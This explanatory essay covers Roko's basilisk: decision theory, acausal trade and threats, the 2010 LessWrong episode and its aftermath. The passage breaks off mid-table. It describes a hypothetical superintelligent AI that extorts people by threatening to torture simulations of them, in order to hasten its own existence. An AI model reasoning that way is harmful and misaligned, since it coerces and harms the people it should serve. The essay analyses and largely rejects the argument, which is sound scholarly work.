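# Roko's Basilisk and the Stability of Threats and Promises in Acausal Bargaining

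## Threats, promises and deals without communication

Roko's basilisk is a thought experiment about a future superintelligent AI that punishes people who knew it might one day exist and did not help to build it. A user called Roko posted the argument in July 2010 on LessWrong, an internet forum about rationality and artificial intelligence. The AI cannot affect the past, and the people it would punish cannot talk to it. Any influence it has on them comes from their guess about what it would do and its ability to work out how they would respond to that guess. Decision theorists call this kind of bargaining acausal because neither side's act affects the other's.

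Some of them think that suitable agents could trade favours in this way across any distance. The dispute over whether such agents could also extort each other has run from 2010 to 2026. Following it requires understanding how a threat differs from a promise, and why certain theories of rational choice favour cooperating with someone one will never meet.

### Threats, promises and the baseline

In *The Strategy of Conflict*, the economist Thomas Schelling (1980) defines a threat as a commitment to an act that the person making it would prefer to avoid. This is narrower than the ordinary meaning, which covers any statement that something unpleasant will happen if a condition is met. A householder who tells a trespasser that she will shoot him is making a threat, because she would much rather not shoot anyone when the time comes. If she says she will call the police, she is only describing what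 she would do anyway, which Schelling suggested calling a "warning".

Once the trespasser has ignored the threat, shooting him can no longer keep him out. Follow-through means carrying out a threat or promise after the behaviour it was meant to influence is already fixed. It leaves whoever does it worse off and cannot change that behaviour. Promises have the same problem, since a borrower who already has the money gains nothing further from the loan by repaying it. Unlike a threat, however, a promise still has to be carried out when it works.

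Schelling found promises harder to define than threats, and eventually treated the two as aspects of one tactic. Philosophers usually distinguish them by comparing outcomes with a baseline. On the standard view, as Kiener describes it in *Coercion*, someone making a threat proposes to make the target worse off for not complying, while someone making an offer proposes to make them better off, so the distinction depends on the baseline chosen. The simplest baseline is what each side would get if nobody made any threat or promise. A threat is then a conditional plan to push the target below its baseline, which the threatener would not otherwise want to carry out. A promise is a conditional plan to lift the other side above its baseline in return for something.

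A mortgage shows one way the line between threats and deals can blur. The bank lends, the borrower promises to repay, and a clause lets the bank take the house if she doesn't. Both sides gain compared with no loan. The clause is closer to a warning than a threat, because a bank with an unpaid debt usually wants the house. It also benefits the borrower, since few banks would lend without it. Schelling makes the same point about a company's legal "right" to be sued, which is a precondition of doing business but looks like a pure liability once a lawsuit arrives. Still, a borrower who has fallen behind and gets a letter about repossession will probably see it as a threat, because she will compare repossession with keeping the house rather than with never getting the loan.

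Changing the baseline can also make a threat look like a promise, as with a ransom demand. The kidnapper is threatening the family if the baseline is the day before the kidnapping, but if it is the day after, "pay and she goes free" offers them an improvement. The demand needs both a threat and a promise, since nobody pays for a hostage they expect to lose anyway. Schelling thought the promises might be harder to arrange. For example, a kidnapper who would like to release his prisoner may find that the prisoner has no convincing way to promise silence.

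To remedy the sliding, the philosopher Harry Frankfurt would ask how the recipient would have fared without any of the proposer's intervention, according to *Coercion* (2026), an ethics course handout on his work. Without the kidnapper's intervention, the family would be at home, so the demand is a threat.

Schelling imagines a buyer who makes a final bid and arranges to suffer a heavy penalty if he ever raises it. Suppose he bids $200,000 for a house but would have paid $210,000. He would rather not walk away, and Schelling treats that reluctance as the mark of a threat. But a seller who refuses still has her house and is no worse off than if he had never made an offer. *Extortion and trade negotiations*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, argues that trade negotiations are full of implicit threats to walk away and become extortion only when a target who resists can end up worse off than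 the default.

According to the same post, people often disagree about what the default is. During the Cuban missile crisis, the Americans took it to be a Cuba without nuclear missiles, while the Soviets took it to be every country's freedom to station missiles with its allies, as the Americans had done in Turkey. If two people will die unless they trade food for water, it isn't clear that "both die" is a sensible default.

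Kiener retells a case from Robert Nozick, whose 1969 article started the modern discussion. A slave owner beats his slave every morning for no particular reason, and one day proposes to skip the next beating in return for some service. This is an offer if the baseline is what normally happens, but a threat if the baseline is what morality requires. Nozick chose the baseline that the slave would prefer. With a baseline of "no threats or promises", the answer instead depends on the owner's motive. The proposal is an offer if the beatings would have happened anyway, and a threat if he began them in order to have something to sell.

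### The prisoner's dilemma, with a stranger and with a copy

The prisoner's dilemma is the standard model of a deal that both sides want and neither can enforce. Two people in separate rooms must each cooperate or defect, once, without talking. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, a paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, use these payoffs:

| | Second player cooperates | Second player defects |
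|---|---|---|
| **First player cooperates** | $1,000,000 each | First gets $0, second gets $1,001,000 |
| **First player defects** | First gets $1,001,000, second gets $0 | $1,000 each |

Each player gets $1,000 more by defecting, whatever the other does. So both defect and leave with $1,000 each, when they could have had $1 million each by cooperating.

This reasoning is correct under causal decision theory (CDT), the rule of choosing the act with the best causal effects, because nothing done in one room affects the other. Defecting is also right under CDT's main rivals when the other player is a stranger whose choice is unrelated to one's own.

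Decision theories disagree when the second player is an exact psychological copy of the first, who weighs the same considerations and reaches the same conclusion. Only two outcomes in the table are then possible, one where both players get $1 million and one where both get $1,000. CDT still recommends defection, because neither player's choice causes the other's. If the first player follows CDT, the copy does too, so both defect and get $1,000 each.

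Evidential decision theory (EDT) instead recommends the act that one would be most pleased to learn one had taken. Learning that one had cooperated would mean that the copy had cooperated too, so EDT recommends cooperating. Logical decision theories, which include timeless, updateless and functional decision theory, also recommend cooperating, but for a different reason. An agent following one of them chooses as if it were settling the output of its decision procedure everywhere that anyone runs or predicts it. Both players run the same procedure, so if its output is "cooperate", both get a million.

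Current language models produce both arguments. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) quotes reasoning from Claude Haiku 4.5, an Anthropic model, in a game of this kind where the prompt stated how similar the two players were. At 80% similarity, one response calculated an expected 1.6 points from cooperating and 1.4 from defecting, and cooperated. Another response at the same setting argued that two rational players would both recognize the dominant option, and defected. A third defected even at 100% similarity. It started from the premise that both players would act alike and concluded that both would defect, which isn't a simple blunder. A player who knows it faces a copy still needs a view about what its choice controls before it can decide what to do.

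### Newcomb's problem

A prediction can serve the same purpose as the copy. In Newcomb's problem, which Nozick brought to philosophers in 1969, an agent faces a transparent box holding $1,000 and an opaque box holding either $1,000,000 or nothing. She may take both boxes or only the opaque one. Before she chooses, a predictor with a record of 99% accuracy puts the million in the opaque box only if it predicts that she will take that box alone. The contents do not change after that.

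The causal theorist takes both. The million is there or it isn't, and either way the visible $1,000 is extra. The evidential theorist takes one box, and the arithmetic is lopsided: one-boxing has an expected value of $990,000 and two-boxing of $11,000. The predictor doesn't even need to be good. If she is right with probability *q* whichever way the agent chooses, one-boxing has the higher expected value whenever

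*q* × 1,000,000 > (1 − *q*) × 1,000,000 + 1,000,

that is, whenever *q* is above 0.5005. The figure comes from Lewis (1979), in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*, who used it to argue that the two puzzles are one. Call defecting "taking the visible thousand", and let each player receive a million exactly when the other declines the thousand. That gives the payoffs in the table above, and each player's choice now serves as a prediction of the other's.

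For Lewis, the prediction in Newcomb's problem needn't come before the agent's choice, and nobody has to think of it as a prediction. Any replica of the agent in a replica of her situation can serve as the prediction, whether it is made of flesh, bits in a computer or beads on an abacus. José Luis Bermúdez later disputed Lewis's claim that the Prisoner's Dilemma and Newcomb's problem are the same problem, and *There are replicas and replicas* (Céspedes 2013) defended it.

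Lewis was a two-boxer and thought it rational to defect however alike the players were. His paper *Why Ain'cha Rich?* takes its title from the obvious taunt against two-boxers, and describes one-boxers as people who see a choice between a million and a thousand. Two-boxers usually reply that Newcomb's problem rewards irrationality. Yudkowsky and Soares concede that a predictor could pay only people who always pick the alphabetically first option, and that this would be no argument for picking that way. But they reply that Newcomb's predictor responds only to what the agent takes, not to how she decides, so anyone can collect the million by predictably taking one box.

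This seems right about the fairness of the test, though it probably won't convert a causal theorist. She can agree that people disposed to one-box end up richer and still hold that, once the boxes are filled, giving up the $1,000 gains her nothing. She would even accept a binding commitment to one-box if it were offered before the predictor predicted her choice. The act CDT would have an agent commit to beforehand can differ from the act it recommends afterwards, and threats depend on the same difference.

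EDT and the logical theories have given the same advice so far, but they differ on the smoking lesion problem. The problem is set in an imaginary world where smoking doesn't cause cancer. Instead, a hidden lesion causes both a love of smoking and, 99% of the time, a fatal cancer. People without the lesion get the cancer only 1% of the time. Smoking is worth $1,000 to the agent, and avoiding the cancer is worth $1,000,000. On the standard reading, EDT recommends abstaining, because smoking would be evidence that the agent has the lesion. CDT recommends smoking. Functional decision theory does too, because a lesion doesn't model anyone's reasoning.

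Yudkowsky and Soares compare an agent and a predictor's model of her to two working calculators on opposite sides of the globe. If one shows 7336 for 6288 + 1048, the other will too, even though neither affects the other.

| | Copy prisoner's dilemma | Newcomb's problem | Smoking lesion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | Defect | Take both boxes | Smoke |
| Evidential | Cooperate | Take one box | Abstain |
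| Functional | Cooperate | Take one box | Smoke |

### From a copy to a trading partner

Acausal trade extends the copy case in stages, starting with distance. The argument for cooperating did not depend on the rooms being close, so it still applies if the copy lives in a part of the universe that no signal from here can ever reach. The philosopher Leslie (1991) imagined a double in an unconnected half of the universe and coined the term "quasi-causing" for what one does there by acting here. For example, one could quasi-cause a bird's death in the other half by throwing a stone at a bird in this half.

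The copy can also be imperfect. By Lewis's 0.5005 figure, a rough resemblance may be enough when the stakes are lopsided. Douglas Hofstadter, who gave the name "superrationality" to cooperation based on shared reasoning, applied the idea to strangers. LessWrong's *Acausal Trade* describes a game of his in which each of twenty players may ask for a billion dollars, and the money is paid only if exactly one asks. If the players all reason alike and settle on a definite yes or no, nobody wins. Their best shared policy is for each to ask with probability one in twenty, which gives about a 38% chance that somebody gets paid.

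In the last stage, the two agents no longer need to be alike. They can have different minds and goals, provided that each can work out what the other would do. LessWrong lists several ways this might happen. An agent might know the other's source code, simulate the other, or know only that the other is a powerful optimiser with a certain goal and infer the other's best policy from that.

An acausal trade is a deal between agents that do not communicate, in which each acts on a prediction of how the other would respond. Each side must predict the other better than chance. Each side's action must depend on its prediction, so that it gives nothing to a partner that would give nothing in return. Both must end up better off than their baselines, so each must have something the other wants. Each must also think the other is likely enough to exist, since neither can check.

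It helps if the agents have different goals. Treutlein (2023), in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, builds a formal model of such deals in which the gains come from diminishing returns. In a simplified version with made-up numbers, one agent wants forests and another wants cathedrals. They live in regions that can never make contact, and each controls 100 units of material in its own region. Each cares about its favourite thing in both regions, and the value it gets from each region is the square root of the material spent on that thing there.

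If the forest agent and the cathedral agent each spend all their material on their own goal, each gets √100 = 10 from its own region and nothing from the other. This is their baseline. If each instead spends half its material on the other's goal, each gets √50 + √50, or about 14.1. Both are then 41% better off, even though nothing has crossed between the regions.

Each agent still has an incentive to cheat. An agent that kept all its material while the other shared would get about 17.1, and one that shared alone would get 7.1, so the trade is itself a prisoner's dilemma. Two CDT agents would both keep their material and stay at 10. LessWrong's answer is that a good enough predictor would also foresee a last-minute change of mind and would have withheld its half. This works only to the extent that the partner can predict the final choice. If it can foresee only general good intentions, cheating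 succeeds.

Doubt about the partner quickly reduces the gains. If each agent sees only a 50% chance that a partner exists who will reciprocate, an even split is still slightly better than no trade, but the best equal exchange is now for each to give 20 units, and the expected gain falls from 41% to about 12%. At a 10% chance, the gain is half of one per cent. Doubt reduces the gain in two ways, because a return favour is less likely to come and a partner with the same doubts sends a smaller one. Treutlein finds this roughly quadratic "double decrease" with square-root returns and a gentler decline with logarithmic ones, so the value of acausal trade depends heavily on how fast returns diminish.

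### The same machinery with a threat in it

An agent can also predict a plan that would harm it. Suppose the cathedral agent plans to spend 20 of its own units on something the forest agent detests unless the forest agent builds cathedrals. Carrying out the plan would push the forest agent below 10. It would also use up the cathedral agent's material and gain it nothing, so by Schelling's test the plan is a threat. The threat is acausal because it can work only if the forest agent predicts it.

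Schelling remarked that a kidnapper can expect no ransom if he cannot contact the family, and that people can sometimes defeat a threat by making themselves unreachable. An acausal threat requires no message, because a target who can predict the threatener can work out the threat for itself.

Threats without communication therefore require prediction and dependence, just as acausal trade does, but not mutual gain. Treutlein is unsure how much this difference matters. His deals involve no explicit threats, which suggests that coercion should have no place in them. But they involve no explicit bargaining either, and he thinks bargaining theory still applies to them, so threats might matter too. If the forest agent would predictably ignore the plan, the cathedral agent might have no reason to adopt it. But the cathedral agent might equally be one that predictably carries out its plans whatever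 the forest agent does, and it is not obvious which of them has to give way.

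## July 2010: Roko's argument and the reaction to it

The threatener in Roko's argument is a superintelligent AI, and its targets are people deciding how much to give to charity. In July 2010 Roko was a prolific and well-regarded writer on LessWrong and an intern at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, the charity now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. LessWrong's founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, worked at the institute on how to make a future superintelligent AI "friendly", meaning it would preserve what humans value. He had proposed that such an AI pursue coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), which is what humanity would want if it knew more and thought better.

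The institute's supporters hoped that this work would reduce existential risk, the risk of human extinction or some equally permanent disaster. If it was as important as they thought, it was hard to say how much money they could justify keeping for themselves and their families. Roko wrote about this problem on 22 July in a post called *Public Choice and the Altruist's Burden*. According to RationalWiki's article *Roko's basilisk*, some donors' partners had threatened to leave them over the money they were giving away.

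The basilisk appeared the next day in a sequel, *Solutions to the Altruist's burden: the Quantum Billionaire Trick*. Parts of the argument were already circulating. Stuart Armstrong had posted on LessWrong in February about an imprisoned AI that threatens its jailer with simulations, and in March about acausal blackmail. A researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute later wrote that Roko's post rested on garbled versions of work the two of them had discussed.

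### The argument in steps

Roko didn't number his premises, and the post was full of forum jargon. Put in order, the argument runs roughly like this:

1. If AI development goes well, a single superintelligent AI will end up in charge of the world, and it will act on CEV.
2. That AI would want to have existed sooner. More than 150,000 people die every day, and every day without it is another day on which some catastrophe could come first.
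3. People who know about existential risk can make the AI arrive sooner, or make it more likely to arrive at all, by donating more.
4. Those people can predict roughly how the AI would treat them, and the AI can work out how that prediction would have affected them. A policy of punishing ungenerous donors could therefore raise donations before the AI exists.
5. An AI that adds up benefits and harms across everybody would accept the suffering of a few donors in return for a much larger benefit to everyone else.
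6. So the AI may have committed itself to punishing people who knew about existential risk and gave less than all of their disposable income to reducing it.
7. Someone who has thought of this argument can predict the AI better than someone who hasn't. The threat has more grip on that person, so the AI has more reason to punish them.
8. Therefore nobody should build an AI that follows CEV.

Roko called the sixth step an "ominous possibility" and did not claim to know that it would happen. In the strange outcome he described, people who had ignored the problem would enjoy a world of plenty, while perhaps the least generous half of those who had worked on it would live in hell. This is a real threat by Schelling's test, because the AI would otherwise have no reason to hurt its own supporters. The punishment would also put them far below their baseline, which is a share in the plenty.

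The fifth step relies on a utilitarian calculation. If punishing 1,000 donors made the AI arrive a day earlier, it would save about 150 lives for each person punished. Roko agreed that this would be unjust, but thought it "the kind of unjust thing that is oh-so-very utilitarian".

CEV isn't utilitarianism, though. It is supposed to follow what people would want on reflection, and it is hard to believe that they would want to torture someone for giving only half her income to prevent human extinction. Yudkowsky later wrote that he had found it obvious that no AI built on CEV would do such a thing. Many later versions of the basilisk repair this step by replacing CEV with an AI whose goal is simply to exist. But Roko meant his argument as an objection to CEV, and these versions give no reason to object to it.

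To punish people who had died before it was built, the AI would have to simulate them and punish the simulations. This works as a threat only if the target cares what happens to a copy. Yudkowsky and others on LessWrong held that a good enough copy of a person is that person. West Coast Stat Views' *I probably should have worked in a Matrix reference* (2026), a blog post, makes fun of this idea, asking whether anyone should be terrified that a character based on them might suffer in a computer simulation. RationalWiki calls the scenario meaningless for people who don't identify with their copies. That seems too strong, since a donor who expected the AI to arrive within her lifetime could fear being punished in person.

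### Alice and Bob

The fourth step is the least familiar, and a model with two agents shows how it is meant to work. Alice lives now, and Bob is a program that somebody will run later. Bob wants Alice to leave him money. Alice is certain that Bob will exist, and she has his source code, so she knows exactly what he will do.

Suppose that Alice can leave Bob $10,000 or nothing. Punishing her would cost Bob $1,000, and she would give $50,000 to avoid it. (The figures are made up.)

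| | Alice leaves $10,000 | Alice leaves nothing |
|---|---|---|
| **Bob's code punishes her for leaving nothing** | Alice −$10,000, Bob +$10,000 | Alice −$50,000, Bob −$1,000 |
| **Bob's code never punishes** | Alice −$10,000, Bob +$10,000 | Alice $0, Bob $0 |

Alice reads the code to find out which row she is in, then picks a column. In the top row she pays, because losing $10,000 is better than losing $50,000. In the bottom row she keeps her money. Bob therefore gets $10,000 if he is the first kind of program, even though he never sends her a message and doesn't exist when she pays.

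If Bob follows CDT, he belongs in the bottom row. By the time he runs, Alice has either left the money or she hasn't, so punishing her would cost him $1,000 and change nothing. She can see in his code that he will reason this way, so she ignores him. If Bob follows a logical decision theory, he can treat his choice as determining what Alice found in his code, because working through the code amounts to running his decision procedure in her head.

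This puts Bob in the position of the agent in Newcomb's problem, with Alice as the predictor. Like the one-boxer, he has to be willing to lose $1,000 for no causal benefit. But he loses it only when the threat has failed, while the one-boxer gives up her $1,000 after a favorable prediction.

Roko's donors know much less than Alice does. Nobody has the source code of a future superintelligence or can be certain that it will exist, as Yudkowsky emphasized in 2014. The model also assumes that Alice will adapt to whichever kind of Bob she finds. If she were known to leave nothing in either row, punishing her would only cost Bob money. Yudkowsky had already written in his first reply to Roko that people should accept good acausal trades and ignore blackmail.

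### Why a believer would feel pressed to give

Someone who takes the argument seriously doesn't have to think it is probably right. Let *C* be the cost to her of giving away all her disposable income, *H* the harm of the punishment, and *p* the probability that the AI will exist and punish her if she doesn't give. Giving looks better whenever

*p* × *H* > *C*.

Suppose giving everything costs her 1 unit of wellbeing a year for 40 years, so *C* is 40, and the punishment costs her 100 units a year for 1,000 years, so *H* is 100,000. A few months after his post, Roko put the probability of the harm he feared at something like 1 in 500. At that probability, her expected loss from not giving is 200 units, five times the cost of giving. She should give if she thinks the probability is above 1 in 2,500.

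A worse punishment makes the required probability smaller. In a passage from *The AI Does Not Hate You* reprinted by West Coast Stat Views, Tom Chivers describes the AI torturing copies for "billions of subjective years". Even one billion years, at 100 units a year, would lower the required probability to 1 in 2.5 billion. Few people can confidently say that a strange argument is less likely than that to be right, which is probably why some readers stayed anxious about an idea they thought was silly.

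The calculation has the same structure as Pascal's wager, the argument that one should live as a Christian because the sacrifice is finite and hell is infinite. Both leave out all but one of the beings that might hand out punishments.

Roko noticed that a donor who gives more out of fear becomes a better target, because she has shown that threats work on her. If the AI punished the least generous half of donors, half of them would face punishment however much they all gave.

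Roko offered a way out, which gave the post its title. According to the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, which Yudkowsky considers obviously correct, everything that can happen does happen in some branch of reality. A donor who buys a lottery ticket therefore wins in some branch. If she has firmly resolved to give all her winnings to AI research, she donates a fortune in that branch, and Roko thought this would fulfill her side of the bargain for the price of a ticket. When a commenter asked whether he was actually doing this, he answered "sure".

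It isn't clear why the AI would accept such a deal. Lottery tickets cost more than they pay out on average, and averaging over branches doesn't change this. An AI that wanted more money spent on its creation would prefer that the donor give the price of the ticket directly.

### Roko's conclusion, and the retellings that reversed it

Roko was arguing against the institute's plan. A commenter on his post remarked that threats of torture would be more likely to send a mob with pitchforks to the institute's gates than to bring in money. Roko replied that he was "on the side of the mob with pitchforks". He wanted the institute to replace CEV with a goal that would not let an AI punish people who were trying to reduce existential risk.

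Most people who have heard of the basilisk have heard the opposite argument, that it gives them a reason to help build the AI. RationalWiki introduces it as a suggestion that people should weigh punishment against reward and therefore support the development of AI. In Chivers's version, the AI addresses the reader and promises not to torture people who work to create it as fast as possible. In a 2018 episode of the comedy *Silicon Valley*, a programmer decides to help with an AI project so that he won't be punished later for staying out of it.

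In both versions, if somebody builds this kind of AI, it will torture people who didn't help. A person who expects the AI to be built anyway may conclude that she should help. Roko thought such torture would be monstrous and concluded that nobody should build the AI. The reversal is still understandable, because he also wrote that a reader could respond to the danger by giving even more. That may look prudent to a donor who can't stop the AI by herself, even if she agrees with Roko about what everyone ought to do together.

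The retellings also widened the group at risk. Roko was worried about donors who knew about existential risk but gave less than they could. In 2010 this was a small group, and many of its members knew each other. In the popular version, the AI punishes anyone who has heard of it.

### The deletion

*Roko's Basilisk or Pascal's?* (Singler, 2018), an anthropologist's study of the basilisk as implicit religion, dates Yudkowsky's reply to 24 July 2010. Yudkowsky called Roko an idiot and, in capital letters, told him not to think in detail about superintelligences that might want to blackmail him. He wrote that only such thinking could give them a motive to carry out the threat. He said he was banning the post to spare people nightmares and to avoid supplying that motive, though he doubted that anyone, including himself, knew enough detail for the danger to be real.

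By RationalWiki's account, he deleted the post and all the discussion under it within four hours. He left a notice saying that the original had caused "actual psychological damage to at least some readers".

The reports of distress grew as people repeated them. In his post, Roko mentioned one person at the institute, who wished to remain anonymous and had been having terrible nightmares about the idea. Those fears came before the post, so it can't have caused them. Yudkowsky referred in his notice to some distressed readers. In 2014 the online magazine Slate reported him as saying that Roko had given several LessWrong users nightmares and brought them to the point of breakdown. There probably were a few such people, since RationalWiki's editors later wrote that frightened LessWrong readers had emailed them for help, but nobody has published a count.

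Roko deleted all his posts and comments and left LessWrong. He came back briefly a few months later and wrote that he wished he "had never learned about any of these ideas". He was posting there again by October 2020, when he opened *Roko's Shortform* (2020), a page for his shorter remarks.

LessWrong's moderators kept removing discussion of the subject for about five years. One user protested by threatening to email right-wing bloggers each time he saw the moderators censor a post. The emails were meant to get a harmful regulation passed, and so make the end of the world very slightly more likely. RationalWiki says that the forum took him seriously and that Yudkowsky did not give in. This was an ordinary threat between people who could talk to each other, and it failed because the target ignored it.

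The ban also removed the replies to Roko, in which commenters had given many reasons for rejecting his argument. A reader who came across the idea elsewhere and was frightened by it could no longer find those reasons on LessWrong.

In a longer explanation on Reddit in 2014, Yudkowsky wrote that he had never thought Roko was right. He was shocked that somebody who believed he had found an idea that would get its readers tortured had immediately published it. He also feared that some unknown variant of the idea might work, and he saw no reason to leave the post up because he thought nobody could benefit from reading it. Critics on the forum have complained that this account is milder than what he wrote in 2010, when he spoke of giving superintelligences a motive. The two accounts are compatible, but the later one leaves out how seriously he seemed to take the danger at the time. He has since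 called removing the post "a huge mistake".

### From forbidden post to popular story

For some months LessWrong users called it "the Forbidden Post". The name "Roko's basilisk" dates from early 2011. A commenter on the original thread had compared the idea to "BLIT", a 1988 story by David Langford in which an image called a basilisk kills anyone who sees it.

The ban made the post famous. A few months after the deletion, an anonymous editor added a paragraph to RationalWiki's article on LessWrong, inferring from Yudkowsky's reaction that people there accepted the argument. The paragraph grew into a separate article, which was the main source on the subject for several years because the people who knew what Roko had written could not discuss it on LessWrong.

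In July 2014 Slate published David Auerbach's article about the basilisk, "The Most Terrifying Thought Experiment of All Time". Auerbach argued that the idea was dangerous only to people who had already committed to timeless decision theory, and that at least some LessWrong members had. In November the webcomic xkcd mentioned the basilisk in the hidden caption of a strip about an AI in a box. In *Todays xkcd*, a LessWrong discussion of the strip, one reader wrote that hushing up Roko's post had been a mistake and that the post should have been "a teaching moment". Another pointed out that an official position buried in long comment threads would never look as convincing as a well-formatted article, even a misleading one.

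LessWrong lifted the ban in October 2015 and published its own page about the basilisk. In a post introducing the page, Rob Bensinger wrote that, contrary to the popular story, the forum's users had mostly rejected Roko's argument, and Roko had meant it as a reason not to build the AI. Bensinger added that websites kept describing the basilisk as a fundraising argument without ever giving an example of anyone using it that way. He thought the ban deserved much of the blame for these misconceptions.

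Some readers found this too kind to the forum. They replied that many LessWrong users had found something like Roko's argument plausible, and that Yudkowsky was unlikely to have banned a topic he considered harmless. Bensinger agreed that Yudkowsky had worried about a variant that might work. The two sides disagreed less than it seemed, since a person can reject an argument and still suspect that someone else could fix it.

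### How many people believed it

The best evidence comes from a 2016 survey of LessWrong readers and former readers, which asked a whole series of questions about the basilisk. Asked whether Roko's argument was correct, 1,469 people answered:

| Answer | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 75 | 5.1% |
| Yes, but its conclusions don't apply for other reasons | 339 | 23.1% |
| No | 1,055 | 71.8% |

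Even the 5% is probably too high. A few per cent of people will say yes to something absurd in almost any survey, and eight of the 75 had said elsewhere that they didn't know what the basilisk was. Only about half of the 75 thought that ideas of this kind were dangerous for reasons of decision theory, which is odd if they believed that a future AI would torture people for ignoring it. The middle answer is harder to interpret, because it could include people who thought the reasoning was valid for ideal agents but not for humans, which is a fairly respectable position.

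Anxiety was more common than belief. About 9% of respondents had felt some anxiety about the basilisk, and another 12% had too but said they worried about everything. When asked for the longest time they had spent worrying, 711 people said an hour or less and 93 said a day or more, including 13 who said at least a month. Auerbach had quoted a friend's remark that believing in the basilisk might be a "referendum on autism". Autistic respondents were somewhat more likely to have been anxious about it, but the difference was much larger for people with anxiety disorders, particularly obsessive-compulsive disorder.

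The survey also asked about donations, which the threat was supposed to elicit. People who thought the argument correct were about twice as likely as others to have given money to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, but so were people who had only worried about the basilisk at some point. The most likely explanation is that people who worry about AI in general tend both to worry about the basilisk and to donate. Those who thought the argument correct had given $6,601 altogether, roughly 5% of the total, which was proportionate to their number. The most common donation among those who had worried was ten dollars, so little that anyone who accepted Roko's premises would still expect to be tortured.

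The respondents chose to take part, and people whom the idea had badly upset may have left the community by 2016, so the survey could have missed the worst cases. Even so, its results make it hard to believe that the basilisk ever had a large following. One exception was Michael Anissimov, a former advocacy director of the institute, who wrote in 2013 that people were foolish not to take the idea seriously. As late as September 2026, Defector's *What If We Could Have A Future?* described the basilisk as popular among "hyper-rationalists, futurists, effective altruists". It is well known among them, since 73% of the 2016 respondents could say what it was, but very few of those people thought it was true.

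### Ziz LaSota

The most notorious person who did take such threats seriously is Ziz LaSota, an American blogger whose followers the press calls Zizians. *En kult af transkønnede veganere trækker et blodspor gennem USA* (Nielsen, 2026), an article in the Danish newspaper Jyllands-Posten, reports that investigators and the press have linked the group to several violent deaths in the United States.

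The New York Times reported in July 2025 that LaSota had been preoccupied with Roko's basilisk. It quoted her blog, where she wrote that she came to believe she "would be tortured until the end of the universe" by a coalition of unfriendly AIs if she kept trying to save the world. Roko described nearly the reverse, a friendly AI that punishes people who do too little to save the world. Someone who believed both threats would expect to risk punishment whether or not they tried to save it.

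Anna Salamon, who directs the Center for Applied Rationality, a training organisation with close ties to LessWrong, told the newspaper that the trouble started earlier. She thinks the belief that AI will either bring utopia or kill everybody already takes people part of the way towards a doomsday cult. Ian Leslie (2025), in *Rationalist Cults of Silicon Valley*, points to the community's habit of following every chain of reasoning to its conclusion, however uncomfortable. LaSota's blog shows that the idea frightened her, but not that it led anyone to violence.

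## Since 2010: follow-through, knowledge and rival AIs

LessWrong readers have rejected Roko's argument for many reasons, but three objections keep coming up. Once the AI exists, it gains nothing by punishing anybody. Nobody alive knows enough about it to be a worthwhile target. And if one possible AI would punish people for keeping their money, another might punish them for giving it away.

Raemon (2023), in *Worrying less about acausal extortion*, writes that LessWrong's moderators hear about once a month from a new user who is frightened of the basilisk or something like it. One frightened user asked the forum for a single clear reason not to worry, received a long list of reasons, and stayed worried. In April 2026 the same user tried to rebut the list in *Roko's basilisk may work on humans*. Readers voted the post down to −8, but it is useful because it addresses the objections one by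 one.

### Punishing people for what they have already done

Punishing people for keeping money they could have donated would take computing power that Roko's AI could use for something it values, and would not make the AI arrive any sooner. In his 2014 explanation on Reddit, Yudkowsky called this "the most blatant obstacle" to the basilisk.

An AI that follows causal decision theory (CDT) has almost no reason to carry out the punishment. CDT counts all the effects of an act, including its effects on onlookers. A kidnapper who kills a hostage gets no money from her family, but the next family may pay sooner. Roko's AI gains nothing similar, because it already runs the world and nobody who watches the punishment can help to create it earlier. The objection is even stronger against the popular version, in which the AI's only goal is to exist, because an AI that is deciding whether to punish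 people already exists.

A CDT agent can still have a reason to become an agent that keeps its threats. If it expects others to predict its behaviour, it can rewrite itself so that future predictors take it seriously. But it will count only the predictions that the rewriting can affect, so it has no reason to honour a threat imagined in 2010. A LessWrong user called Tailcalled made this argument to the worried user, who replied that the AI might have absorbed a logical decision theory before it became powerful. Tailcalled answered that learning about a theory doesn't mean adopting it. Nobody knows which theory a future AI would follow, and the responses from Claude Haiku 4.5 described earlier suggest that a single model can reason in more than one way.

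People could also avoid the problem by building an AI that values punishing non-helpers for its own sake. By Schelling's test, its punishments would be warnings, because it would want to carry them out anyway. This requires no acausal reasoning, only builders who are afraid that somebody else will build the same thing first. As one LessWrong commenter pointed out, the builders would all have to expect this peculiar kind of AI and no other. It is hard to see why they would, when any of them could build an AI that punishes nobody.

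Logical decision theories reopen the question because they consider more than the effects of the final act. MIRI's *Decisions are for making bad outcomes inconsistent* (2017) defines functional decision theory as recommending the output with "the best effects across all instances of that algorithm". For Bob, those effects include the $10,000 he gets when Alice reads his code and pays.

Yudkowsky acknowledged in 2014 that most arguments for cooperating in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma also count against the follow-through objection, if one models blackmail the same way. So anyone who recommends cooperating with a copy needs another reason to dismiss the basilisk.

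The same move helps the AI that only wants to exist. Updateless decision theory picks the policy that an agent would have wanted before it learned anything about its situation, including the fact that it exists. *Roko's basilisk may work on humans* therefore gives the AI the slightly different goal of existing in as many possible worlds as it can. The AI must carry out the punishment in this world in order to exist in others. This is consistent, but only an AI that cares about other possible worlds would do it.

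Causal theorists will not accept that punishing is rational just because Bob ends up richer. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, a critique of the theory, Schwarz (2018) describes it as standard lore that being irrational is sometimes better for you, and lists blackmail among the examples. On this view, Bob may be lucky to be disposed to punish, but punishing Alice is still a mistake when the time comes.

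The LessWrong post *Dissolving confusion around functional decision theory* instead accepts functional decision theory but argues that Roko misapplied it. In its account, decision theory is about what source code an agent should run. The post argues that the basilisk did not control its own source code and could not follow a strategy settled before anybody had written that code. On this view, a proper understanding of the theory would make the basilisk harmless.

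This seems too quick. The agent in Newcomb's problem didn't design her own brain either, but under functional decision theory she should still take one box, because the predictor's model of her depends on how she decides. If the donors' expectations depended on the AI's reasoning in the same way, it wouldn't matter that the AI did not exist yet. Whether that is possible depends on what the donors know.

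### What the target would have to know

Yudkowsky's other objection in 2014 was that the AI would prefer to bluff. Ideally, people would believe in the punishment and donate, and the AI would never spend anything on hurting those who didn't. Alice can rule this out because she has Bob's code. Suppose instead that she has only a general idea of what he is like, and that Bob might be a program that looks as if it punishes but doesn't. With the figures used earlier, Bob gets the following:

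| | Alice can tell which Bob she faces | Alice can't tell |
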